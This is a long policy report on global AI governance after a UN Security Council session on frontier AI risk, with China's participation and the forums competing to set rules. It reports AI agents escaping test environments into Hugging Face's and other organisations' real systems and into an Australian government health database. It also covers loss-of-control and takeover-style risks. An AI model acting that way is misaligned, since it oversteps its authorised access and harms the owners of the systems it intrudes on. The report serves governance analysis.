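# China's role and the limits of consensus in global AI rules after the 2026 UN Security Council session

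## The Security Council session of 23 September 2026 and the two arguments that followed

International AI governance is the attempt by governments to set common rules for how companies and states develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Governments work through several bodies, including the United Nations (UN), the G20 group of large economies and smaller coalitions of states, and the United States and China also deal with each other directly. They have agreed on little so far. Governments and companies disagree about what the risks are, what safeguards are needed and who should set them, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

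On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build some of the most capable AI models, told the UN Security Council that people could lose control of AI and asked governments for common safeguards. The session added to a debate about who has to take part in global AI rules, especially China, and whether talks that need everyone's agreement can produce them in time.

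A norm, in this debate, is a rule of conduct that states accept for themselves and expect of others, whether or not it is legally binding. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The principal rivals are the states whose developers lead in AI and compete with one another, above all the United States and China. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, calls these two countries the "two dominant players" in AI development.

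### The Security Council and what a briefing can do

The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its 15 members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, hold permanent seats, and each can veto a substantive resolution by voting no. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten to two-year terms. Large countries outside the permanent five resent this arrangement. The Deccan Herald opinion article *Intent and inclusion* complains that India has to speak on the Council's business from the back benches of the Assembly or during an occasional two-year term.

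A Security Council resolution can bind every UN member, because the UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions. A briefing creates no new obligations. Invited speakers inform the Council, and its members respond with statements, but they do not vote on a draft as part of the briefing. Council members sometimes agree on a statement around such a meeting, which the Council's president then reads out, but it carries less weight than a resolution.

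The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members. The president can put a subject of its choice on the programme, usually as the main event of the month. France held the presidency in September 2026.

### Why France called the meeting

The immediate cause of the session was a run of incidents with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated test environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). More incidents followed, and on the day of the session Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent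 had accessed a government database of health statistics (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each called for AI development to slow down, and for the United States and China to discuss guardrails, while continuing to improve their own models.

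France moved quickly, and on 14 September a French diplomatic source said the Council would probably meet on AI the following week, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026). The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, gave his reasons in an essay of 30 October for the French review Le Grand Continent, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He wrote that the accidents had happened even though both companies had promised to secure their models better, and that the accidents proved a model can act outside the limits its designers intended. He added that it would be naive to think governments had heard about every incident.

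The Council's mandate is peace and security, which does not automatically cover every frightening technology. France therefore argued that AI makes dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The Center on International Cooperation explains that this reasoning places frontier AI within the Council's mandate.

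In the General Assembly's annual debate, held at the same time as the Council session, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI. Four years earlier, five delegations had raised it. China's president, Xi Jinping, was also travelling to Washington that week for a state visit with AI on the agenda.

### The session

The meeting, titled "Artificial intelligence and international security", was a ministerial-level briefing, so governments could send ministers instead of their usual ambassadors. Barrot chaired it. Britain sent its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, and the United States sent Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. UN ambassador Fu Cong spoke for China, and a deputy ambassador spoke for Russia. The American, Chinese and British statements differed widely.

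Four outside speakers came before the governments. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) gave the planned order:

- Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025;
- Altman, who attended in person;
- Amodei, by video link;
- Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, also by video link.

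Three of the four run companies, and none of those companies is Chinese.

No resolution or agreed statement appears to have come out of the meeting. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* ("Security Council discusses AI development and the response to security risks"), an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (尚 and 谭, 2026), describes a series of speeches and mentions no adopted text. Barrot, chairing the meeting, urged states to write rules together within the UN and to build a global governance mechanism. In his October essay, he called the session the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI that would take time but could not be reversed.

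### What the four speakers asked for

Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, made the most detailed requests. He first called for a ban on building AI capable of large-scale harm, whether by companies or states. To enforce the ban, he would require developers to convince outside experts, before training a system and again before releasing it, that the step is safe. Governments would license frontier AI, as they do in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and require liability insurance. Developers would monitor and report all security incidents, using a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism.

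A government could introduce much of this alone, because licensing, insurance and independent review are ordinary tools of national law. Several governments would have to agree on the common definition, the shared reporting and the international agreements Bengio wanted as a guarantee that AI is safe by design.

According to Bengio, the companies admit that their products carry catastrophic risks but say that a race forces them to continue and that they would slow down if they could. He replied that the race "is not a law of nature" and that the companies created it through their own choices. He said they could slow down today, though nobody should count on it.

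Altman asked for international cooperation on standards for evaluating what frontier systems can do, assessing their risks, building safeguards, and keeping humans in oversight. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 published a detailed account of the speech, *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026). Altman described two kinds of serious danger. The first was losing control of the future if AI advances too fast for people to follow it or step in. He was especially wary of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more of the work of building AI, because it could make progress much faster. The second was concentrated power, where one person, company or country uses the strongest models to impose its view of the world on everyone else.

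On the first danger, Altman proposed that developers should not train a model without an extremely strong case that humans can control it. He said that people put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 1% or 0.1%, and that all of these figures are too high. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his promise that OpenAI, having slowed down on its own before, would do so again. That promise does not depend on competitors or China acting first, but his appeal to governments did depend on cooperation. He reminded the Council that countries that compete, and do not much like each other, have come together before over a powerful new technology.

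Amodei's list was shorter and closer to a negotiating agenda. He wanted governments to agree that AI must not help anyone build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports these requests and says that Amodei and Altman both asked the world to keep the power of AI out of the hands of any one company or country. Verification, which means checking that another party keeps its commitments, is the hardest item here because outsiders cannot check a state's promises about a model they are not allowed to examine.

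Delangue received little coverage. He heads the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July, and he spoke over what AsiaOne called a "glitchy" connection. 尚 and 谭 group him with the other three, all of whom held that AI's rapid development brings risks and regulatory problems.

Bengio and the two laboratory chiefs agreed on more than their tone suggests. All three wanted common standards or definitions across borders, and feared both loss of control and concentrated power. They disagreed about how far to trust the companies. Bengio would make a licence depend on companies proving their case to outsiders before training begins. Altman's test for training appears nearly as strict, but a company could apply it to itself.

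### The Council's earlier meetings on AI

Some press reports called this the Council's second meeting on AI, which is wrong. It was at least the fourth formal one.

The United Kingdom held the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024. In December 2023, Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised an "Arria-formula" meeting, an informal gathering outside the Council's official sessions, on AI and hate speech. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, lists these meetings in its *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The December 2024 meeting, held on the 19th, was the Council's 9,821st. It had nineteen speakers and lasted a little over two hours, according to Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024).

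South Korea called the third formal meeting for 24 September 2025 and made it an open debate, in which states outside the Council may also speak. President Lee Jae Myung was to chair it. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published the day before, listed the expected briefers as UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Yejin Choi of Stanford University, and Bengio, who was therefore not new to the Council in 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, many delegations raised military AI and autonomous weapons, which set the meeting apart from the General Assembly's debate a day later on AI's social, economic and scientific effects.

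The Council returned to AI on 2 September 2026 with an informal dialogue, which the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* mentions. France's session followed on 23 September. The Center calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including the possible loss of human control. Members had mostly discussed how people might use AI at earlier meetings, but now they also had to consider what AI systems might do against instructions.

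### The two arguments

Two arguments ran through the commentary that followed, an October column in the Indian Express included. Other people had made parts of both before or during the session, and their versions make it possible to lay the reasoning out step by step. One argument is about participation:

1. The risks of frontier AI cross borders, so no state can contain them alone.
2. A few rival states, above all the United States and China, hold the capability from which the risks come.
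3. Rules that omit any of these rivals fail, because the risky work continues wherever the rules do not reach.

The conclusion is that global AI norms need China and the other principal rivals at the table.

Bengio made much the same point as the first premise when he told the Council that it faced a threat none of its members could contain alone. The July break-in is a small illustration, since the agents of an American company intruded on a platform with roots in two countries. Vashistha (2026) supports the second premise in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, which describes an intensifying contest between Washington and Beijing while the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Vashistha worries about the countries outside the contest, whereas the argument from participation is that nothing can work without the two dominant powers.

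The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is based on the idea of displacement, that when a rule restrains some actors, the risky activity moves to others outside the rule or speeds up there. The companies make the same point about themselves when they say a race keeps them from slowing down. Bengio's reply to them is that a race is a set of choices, and if he is right, this would apply to governments too.

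"Fail" could also mean either that a rule without China would achieve nothing or that it would achieve less than a rule with China. Only the first meaning makes China's participation necessary for an effective rule.

The other argument is about pace:

1. Talks open to all states need consensus, which means that they adopt a decision without a vote because no participant formally objects.
2. Consensus takes years.
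3. Frontier AI changes within months.

It follows that universal talks cannot keep up with AI, and that the rules they produce will cover systems that developers have already replaced.

Russia illustrated the first premise at the session. Its representative told the Council that dialogue on AI must be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, and that states should decide on controls at national level (reported by 尚 and 谭). The usual evidence for the second premise is the UN group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, pointed out in 2025 that the group had worked on the subject in Geneva for over a decade. By then, Guterres had repeatedly called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026.

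On the third premise, Altman warned that AI can outpace institutions more easily as it becomes more capable and autonomous, and his remarks on self-improvement imply that the gap could widen. Autonomous weapons were prominent in the Council's September 2025 debate, and a year later it was discussing agents that had escaped from their developers' tests, which gives some sense of how fast AI is changing.

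The two arguments do not fit together neatly. The first is that certain states should be present, and the second is that it is risky to use a procedure in which every state present can hold up the result. Anyone who accepts both will tend to favour a small group that includes the principal rivals. China had a permanent seat and a veto at the Council session on 23 September, so the first argument must concern some other kind of absence.

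## In what sense China was absent

China, a permanent member of the Security Council, was present when the Council met on 23 September 2026. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for a larger UN role in governing AI, as Xinhua reported in *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) ("China calls for AI to do good and benefit humanity"). He returned to the subject on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Anyone who argues that global AI norms need China's participation must therefore mean more than its presence in the Council.

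### Four ways of being at the table

People use the phrase "at the table" for at least four different things:

- having a seat, which gives a state the right to take part in a body's meetings and decisions;
- speaking, which puts a position on record;
- signing, which attaches a government's name to an agreed text;
- accepting an obligation that others can check, which takes both a specific commitment and some means of verification.

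These are not cumulative. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke on 23 September without a seat. A government can add its name to a summit declaration after the summit ends. A binding Council resolution applies even to the 178 UN members that have no seat on the Council, whether or not they have spoken on the matter.

A promise to "promote trustworthy AI" is not checkable, because no particular conduct would clearly break it. A promise to tell other governments within three days whenever an AI agent escapes from a test is specific enough, but it would be checkable only if someone outside the country could find out about escapes. A checkable commitment need not be a treaty, since rival states can also check some political promises.

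"China" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the Chinese government or the Chinese companies that build frontier models. Only the government can hold a seat or commit the country, but the companies know the most about what their models do in testing. Of the two, only the government was in the room on 23 September.

### The invitations to DeepSeek and Moonshot

The day before the session, two people familiar with the plans told Reuters that DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, would probably address the Council alongside several American companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week*). One of them said that several Chinese companies had been invited, including the AI developer Moonshot, and that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was unlikely to attend himself. One also warned that the plans could change at the last minute. Neither DeepSeek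 nor Moonshot had answered Reuters' request for comment, whereas an OpenAI spokesperson had confirmed a week earlier that Altman would attend.

On the same day, a French official gave a list of four speakers, published by The Brussels Times, that included no Chinese company. France was chairing the meeting, so its list deserved more weight than anonymous accounts of the plans. But on 23 September, Zhang (2026) still expected both DeepSeek and Moonshot to brief the Council, in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, an article in the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times. Zhang cited Reuters, but in Stanciuc's account of the Reuters story, Moonshot had an invitation and only DeepSeek was likely to speak.

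Reuters itself no longer mentioned a Chinese speaker in the summary of its preview that day, *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* (2026), which names OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Its later report, carried by BNN Bloomberg, lists executives of the same three companies as "among those" who addressed the Council. That wording allows for other speakers, but 尚 and 谭, writing for China's state news agency Xinhua, count four invited speakers and name them all. They mention no Chinese company, though Xinhua would have had good reason to include one.

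No Chinese company spoke, and none is known to have sent a written statement. The reason is not publicly known. The companies may have declined, the Chinese government may have discouraged them, or the invitations may never have gone beyond informal soundings. The evidence does not favour any of these explanations. It gives little support to the idea that France shut Chinese companies out, because the one detailed report says they received invitations. Nor does it show a Chinese boycott, since Fu took part.

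The empty places did not affect what the Council could decide, because outside speakers have no vote and cannot commit the country their company comes from. Two American chief executives, Altman and Amodei, asked for common international safeguards, but their presence brought the United States no closer to an obligation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then warned the same meeting that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by the Center on International Cooperation).

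The Council did lose information. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the platform reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents had taken over five days, according to Stanciuc. Companies can supply this kind of detail, which ambassadors usually lack. No Chinese developer told the Council whether its own agents had done anything similar, so the cases behind the discussion came from American laboratories. The members could not tell from these cases whether Chinese laboratories had fewer incidents or had disclosed fewer.

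Two Chinese commentators had explained before the session why the companies' presence would matter. Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese institute that studies AI strategy, told Zhang that the invitations might reflect a wider recognition that AI governance needs all the major technology players. Chen Jing of the Society for the Study of Technological and Strategic Trends made a similar point, but included developing countries as well. Both assumed that DeepSeek and Moonshot would attend. They had expected to praise the session, but it fell short by their standard.

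### What the speakers' ranks show

Britain sent its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, while the United States sent a White House adviser and China sent its ambassador. The meeting was designed for ministers, so China's choice could look like a snub.

A representative's rank is still informative, because a minister can make a political announcement with personal authority and bargain with other ministers outside the chamber. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Miliband used the occasion to say that Britain would make the control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027. An ambassador mostly delivers a position that their government has already settled. But China has the same vote and veto whoever represents it, and so does Russia, which sent only a deputy ambassador.

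Who attends also depends on the time of year, because foreign ministers are in New York every September for the General Assembly. Britain had sent its deputy prime minister to the Council's AI debate a year earlier, which the United Nations covered in *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. British interest in AI is unlikely to have fallen by 2026, after a summer in which AI agents escaped.

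Xi Jinping was meanwhile on his way to Washington, where he landed on the afternoon of 23 September, according to CRI's *중국 대표 "AI의 더 나은 방향·더 선한 방향으로의 발전 촉구* (2026), a Korean-language page of the Chinese state broadcaster. That month, the Chinese and US governments agreed to set up an incident channel, a line of communication on serious AI incidents. The timing is consistent with a Chinese preference for dealing with Washington directly, but it is weak evidence for one because governments plan state visits long in advance and France called its meeting at short notice.

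The Paris summit in February 2025 shows how little a delegate's rank predicts whether a country will support the outcome. The United States sent its vice-president, JD Vance. He and his predecessor, Kamala Harris, are the highest-ranking Americans to have attended any of the AI summits. The United States then declined to endorse the summit's main text.

### The summits on AI and who endorsed their texts

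Governments have held two series of AI summits outside the UN. One began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 with a focus on the safety of frontier AI, and broadened as it moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The other, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), deals with military uses of AI. A government endorses a summit text by allowing the host to list it as a supporter. The texts are political declarations, not treaties.

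| Summit | Main text | China attended | China endorsed | United States attended | United States endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
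| The Hague (military), February 2023 | Call to Action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul (military), September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A Coruña (military), February 2026 | Pathways to Action | Yes | No | Yes | No |

China and the United States both attended all seven meetings. China endorsed four of the texts and the United States five, too small a difference to make China an outsider. Both endorsed the same three texts. Neither endorsed the A Coruña text, and only 35 of the 85 participating countries did.

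The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced more than one text. Ten countries and the European Union adopted a declaration at a leaders' session in which China did not take part. Ministers from a larger group met the next day and issued the statement in the table. China attended that meeting but endorsed neither text, while the United States endorsed both.

Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at that summit, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would identify severe risks in its models and what it would do if it could not keep them within limits. Outsiders can check whether a company has published its framework, but they cannot easily check whether the company follows it. A claim that "China" was absent has to specify whether it means the state, which did not sign in May 2024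 but spoke at the Security Council in 2026, or the companies, which did not speak there.

The record also shows that the two governments can endorse the same text when its wording is general. In 2024 each backed the other's resolution on AI in the General Assembly, where such resolutions are recommendations. The Bletchley Declaration recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic harm, and encouraged transparency from developers, but it did not require any government to stop, report or open anything. Such endorsements are evidence of shared concern, but they give little indication of what limits either government would accept on its own laboratories.

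### How the United States and China compare

Both countries had seats and spoke at the session on 23 September. China has also promoted its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Fu described to the Council as the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI. Xinhua reports that he called it an open platform and invited more countries to join, but its account of his speech mentions no duties for members. The organisation is therefore evidence that China wants a place in AI governance, but not yet that it has accepted limits.

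At summits outside the Council, China and the United States have each signed some texts and refused others. The September session offered them nothing to sign. Neither was among the four Council members that issued a statement on AI on 31 December 2025. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes that statement's careful wording to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

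Neither country has accepted a general international obligation on frontier AI that others can check. None of the seven summit texts gives an outside body the right to inspect a laboratory, test a model before release or examine the records of an incident. The United States came closer to a legal commitment in September 2024, when it signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has not ratified the treaty, so it is not a party. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is narrower, and its value as a check will depend on what each side must report.

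Domestic rules matter, but they do not fill this gap. On 14 September 2026 Chinese authorities published version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which Zhang describes as an updated classification of risks with recommendations on technical countermeasures and governance. China can therefore regulate AI actively without owing other countries anything specific. The same is true of the United States, where several states have passed laws on frontier developers. A rival government can read these rules, but it has no agreed right to check whether the laboratories comply with them.

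The commentary can therefore fairly say that China was absent in two senses. Chinese developers did not address the Council, and China has no checkable international obligation on frontier AI. The United States has no such obligation either, so it would be misleading to present this as peculiar to China. A complaint that China did not sign is also fair if it names the text, such as the 2024 Blueprint for Action, which the United States endorsed and China did not. The Chinese government was present at the session and the main summits.

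### A state that attends everything and accepts no obligation

Suppose a state holds a seat in every forum, sends ministers, speaks often and endorses any declaration that requires nothing of it, while its laboratories carry on as before. Whether this state is "at the table" depends on why its presence was supposed to matter.

The argument from participation depends on the fear of displacement, and by that measure the imagined state is absent. A company avoiding restrictions could work there as freely as if the state had never attended a meeting. Rivals would have the same reason as before to keep racing, since they could not tell whether anyone there was holding back.

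China's attendance would still have some value. Officials who meet regularly learn what the others fear, whom to call in an emergency and which terms they define differently. Statements that nobody enforces can also harden into norms once domestic critics and foreign governments begin to quote them. But none of this happens automatically, and where decisions need consensus, a state that accepts no obligations can use its place in the talks to weaken or delay those that others would have accepted, which it could not do from outside.

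A country can also follow an agreement's rules without signing it. When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, France stayed out but declared that it would behave like the states that joined. It became a party only in 1992. In such cases, other governments have to rely on the country's word and on what they can observe, and a model on a private server is harder to observe than a nuclear test.

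The United States and China are both more like the state that attends everything than like France in 1968. They attend, speak and endorse general texts, but have kept their freedom of action over frontier AI. Those who want China "at the table" already largely have its attendance. If they want restraint that others can confirm, another invitation will not secure it, and the same demand applies to the United States.

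## What the United States, China and other governments disagree about

The American and Chinese governments have both avoided verifiable international limits on frontier AI, but they defend this in opposite ways. The United States argues that no global institution should govern AI. China wants AI governed under the UN and criticizes countries that form exclusive technology blocs. Britain, France, Brazil and India each agree with one or the other on some questions and with neither on the rest.

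### Whether a global institution should govern AI

On 22 September 2026, the day before the Security Council met, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and would encourage the technology instead of holding it back, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took the same position at the Council. In remarks quoted by the Center on International Cooperation, he warned against a drift toward global governance but left room for governments to talk about AI. Borenstein and Peltz report that he also said worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global structure. He instead offered "allies and partners" a share in the benefits.

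One reason the administration has given is that fear of AI distracts from its uses. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that Vice-President JD Vance had tried at the Paris summit to move the conversation from safety to opportunity. Kratsios described even the problems AI raises as opportunities. Another reason is that Trump wants to win the race with China, and a limit that slowed American laboratories but not Chinese ones would work against that. Trump also says the United States needs no new AI-specific regulation, according to a Reuters report carried by the Luxembourg news site Chronicle.lu, so his administration is unlikely to accept such rules from abroad.

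The United States held this position before the incidents of summer 2026. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes American opposition at the Council's debate in September 2025, a day before the UN launched a yearly forum on AI governance. The same administration negotiated the incident channel with China, so its position does not rule out every agreement.

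The incidents are the best argument against a purely national system. Australians had no say in how OpenAI ran the agent that got into their government's health statistics, and under such a system they would have none next time. The US government could answer that Australia is free to pass its own laws and take up the matter directly, and that a global body would probably not have prevented the intrusion. That is a fair answer for a close ally with good access to the White House, but it offers less to a small state without the expertise to investigate an intrusion or the influence to demand an explanation.

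Critics also say that American refusal leaves others to write the rules. Two months before the session, China and 28 other countries founded an AI organisation in Shanghai. If its members eventually adopt common technical standards, American companies that want to sell in those countries will have to meet them. The United States replies that rules written without it cannot control what happens inside American laboratories, where much of the riskiest work takes place. This argument is largely right about frontier safety but weaker on trade, because buyers can set conditions on what they purchase wherever the seller is based.

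On the other side of the dispute, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in September for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. By 24 November he was pressing states to create a global safety framework within a year, according to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026). Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the Assembly that failing to regulate AI and the big technology companies would be an "unforgivable historical omission". He accused a handful of companies of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel on AI.

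France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the Council that governments must regulate AI, as they did nuclear energy, to gain its benefits and avoid the worst. The comparison supports creating a global institution but gives little help in designing one. Nuclear inspectors count scarce physical material, whereas anyone with a copy of an AI model can make another. Inspectors could more easily count the chips and data centres used to train the largest models, but they would learn much less about models that already exist.

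Like the United States, Russia prefers national control, but it wants dialogue between governments to continue by consensus. 尚 and 谭 report that its representative also told the Council that reducing the risks of AI begins with human control over what AI does.

### Which forum should lead

Governments that want international rules disagree about which body should write them. France brought frontier AI to the Security Council, arguing that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. A sceptic could reply that expertise is not a weapon, and that the same reasoning would give the Council authority over much of modern chemistry. An AI agent that accidentally escapes from a test is also very different from the wars and threats of war that the Council usually handles.

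France has a precedent in Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in 2004. It obliges every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. The Council was responding to a general danger rather than to a particular attack or country. Some governments complained that 15 states were legislating for the whole world, but the resolution remains in force. It makes France's case fairly strong for AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, and weaker for loss of control over AI. In practice, the veto is a bigger obstacle than the Council's mandate. The United States and Russia can each veto a resolution, and both told the Council that they prefer national control.

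China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, but didn't say which UN body should lead. According to Xinhua, he wanted developing countries to have more representation and a stronger voice, and governments to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards. He wanted this to lead to a global framework with broad consensus. The General Assembly suits these aims better than the Security Council does, because each of its 193 members has one vote and most are developing countries.

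The UN already has a forum for such discussions, the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It covers safe development, the shortage of AI capacity in poorer countries, how national rules fit together, and the social and economic effects of AI. The first meeting opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026), a briefing written for a policy forum later that month, describes it as part of a summer of meetings at which the United States and China moved further apart.

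The obvious objection to China's position is that supporting the UN requires little of it while no binding text is on offer. China can praise the forum and win goodwill among developing countries without changing its laboratories, and it could veto any binding Council resolution. Chinese diplomats could reply that any government that backs a process before its result is known commits itself to little, and that Washington has rejected even the process. They could add that a country that keeps calling the UN the main channel will find it embarrassing to reject the result. Embarrassment is some deterrent, but it has not stopped permanent members from using the veto on other subjects. China's position will be easier to judge once a draft includes a request for access to laboratories or incident records.

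Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was not leading on AI but had not yet been shut out.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's support for the UN is also in tension with its decision to build a separate organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the signatories, and describes the organisation as a push to shape global governance outside the UN system. Laos also signed. The membership may have grown since, as Fu was still inviting countries to join in late September.

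WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation, not a UN agency. Under its founding agreement, as summarised in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), members commit to the purposes of the UN Charter, wide consultation and a "people-centered" approach. The organisation is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair.

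The summary lists these aims but no powers to go with them, such as authority to issue binding rules, inspect developers, investigate incidents or penalise members. On this evidence, WAICO mainly promotes cooperation. It could still come to influence rules, for example by recommending technical standards that its members then write into their own laws.

*Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called the organization China's answer to "the call of the Global South". He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. An average of 1,000 places a year is modest for the whole developing world, but the offer is more concrete than the general declarations common in this field.

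Guterres attended the signing and told the conference the next day that every nation needs a seat at the table. His presence helps China argue that WAICO complements the UN. That argument is reasonable as long as WAICO trains officials and shares expertise. It would be harder to defend if WAICO began to set standards, because a country outside it would then have to accept standards it had no vote on or persuade the UN to repeat the work.

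The absence of the United States limits what WAICO can do about frontier AI. Its members can agree on how to buy and use AI, but they have authority over only one of the two leading groups of developers. WAICO could still matter for safety if China were willing to accept obligations on its own laboratories through the organisation, but nothing in the published aims suggests that it is.

India did not join WAICO. Its absence is the most awkward one for a body that claims to speak for the Global South, because India is the world's most populous country and hosted the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Rivalry with China is the most likely reason, but it cannot be the only one, since India is a founding member and the second-largest shareholder of the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The bank lends money and gives its shareholders votes, whereas WAICO mostly offers influence,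 most of which China stands to gain as host.

The strongest argument against India's choice to stay out of WAICO is that founders shape an organisation's working practices and early standards, which later members have to accept. India can reply that it has no obligations to WAICO as an outsider, can join later when the terms are known, and can press its views in other forums.

BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes both India and China. In July 2025 its leaders issued a statement on AI that put the UN at the centre of global governance. The group adopted its latest declaration in September 2026, when India held the chair. Members adopt these declarations by consensus but are not bound by them. Brazil, Russia, Indonesia and Ethiopia, which all belong to BRICS, helped to found the Chinese-led WAICO, but India did not. Governments can agree that developing countries deserve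 more say in AI and still disagree about whether WAICO is the way to get it.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain has chosen a smaller forum than the UN, the G20, whose members are the European Union, the African Union and 19 countries, including the United States, China and India. The G20 has no treaty or permanent secretariat, so the country holding the presidency has unusual influence over the agenda. Britain takes over the presidency for 2027 and will host the leaders' summit in Manchester in November, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026).

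The foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain wanted a single set of global standards. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave the plan a name, the "Manchester Compact", and a central principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails that he wants governments to agree on:

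- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third could become commitments that others can check, if the final text defines an incident, sets a reporting deadline and specifies who counts as independent. The first is closer to an unsolved research problem, so a government could hardly promise to achieve it by a certain date. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami. The British government will announce its full G20 priorities only after that summit, according to a ministerial answer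 of 27 November in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China to join a compact on AI. The G20 normally issues its texts by consensus, so an American refusal could block the compact or reduce it to general language. Britain could argue that the G20 presidency gives it a year of meetings with both governments, and that either would find it hard to reject a principle such as human control in public. It could also publish a text for willing countries only. That would keep the United States from blocking the text, but would lose the main advantage of using the G20.

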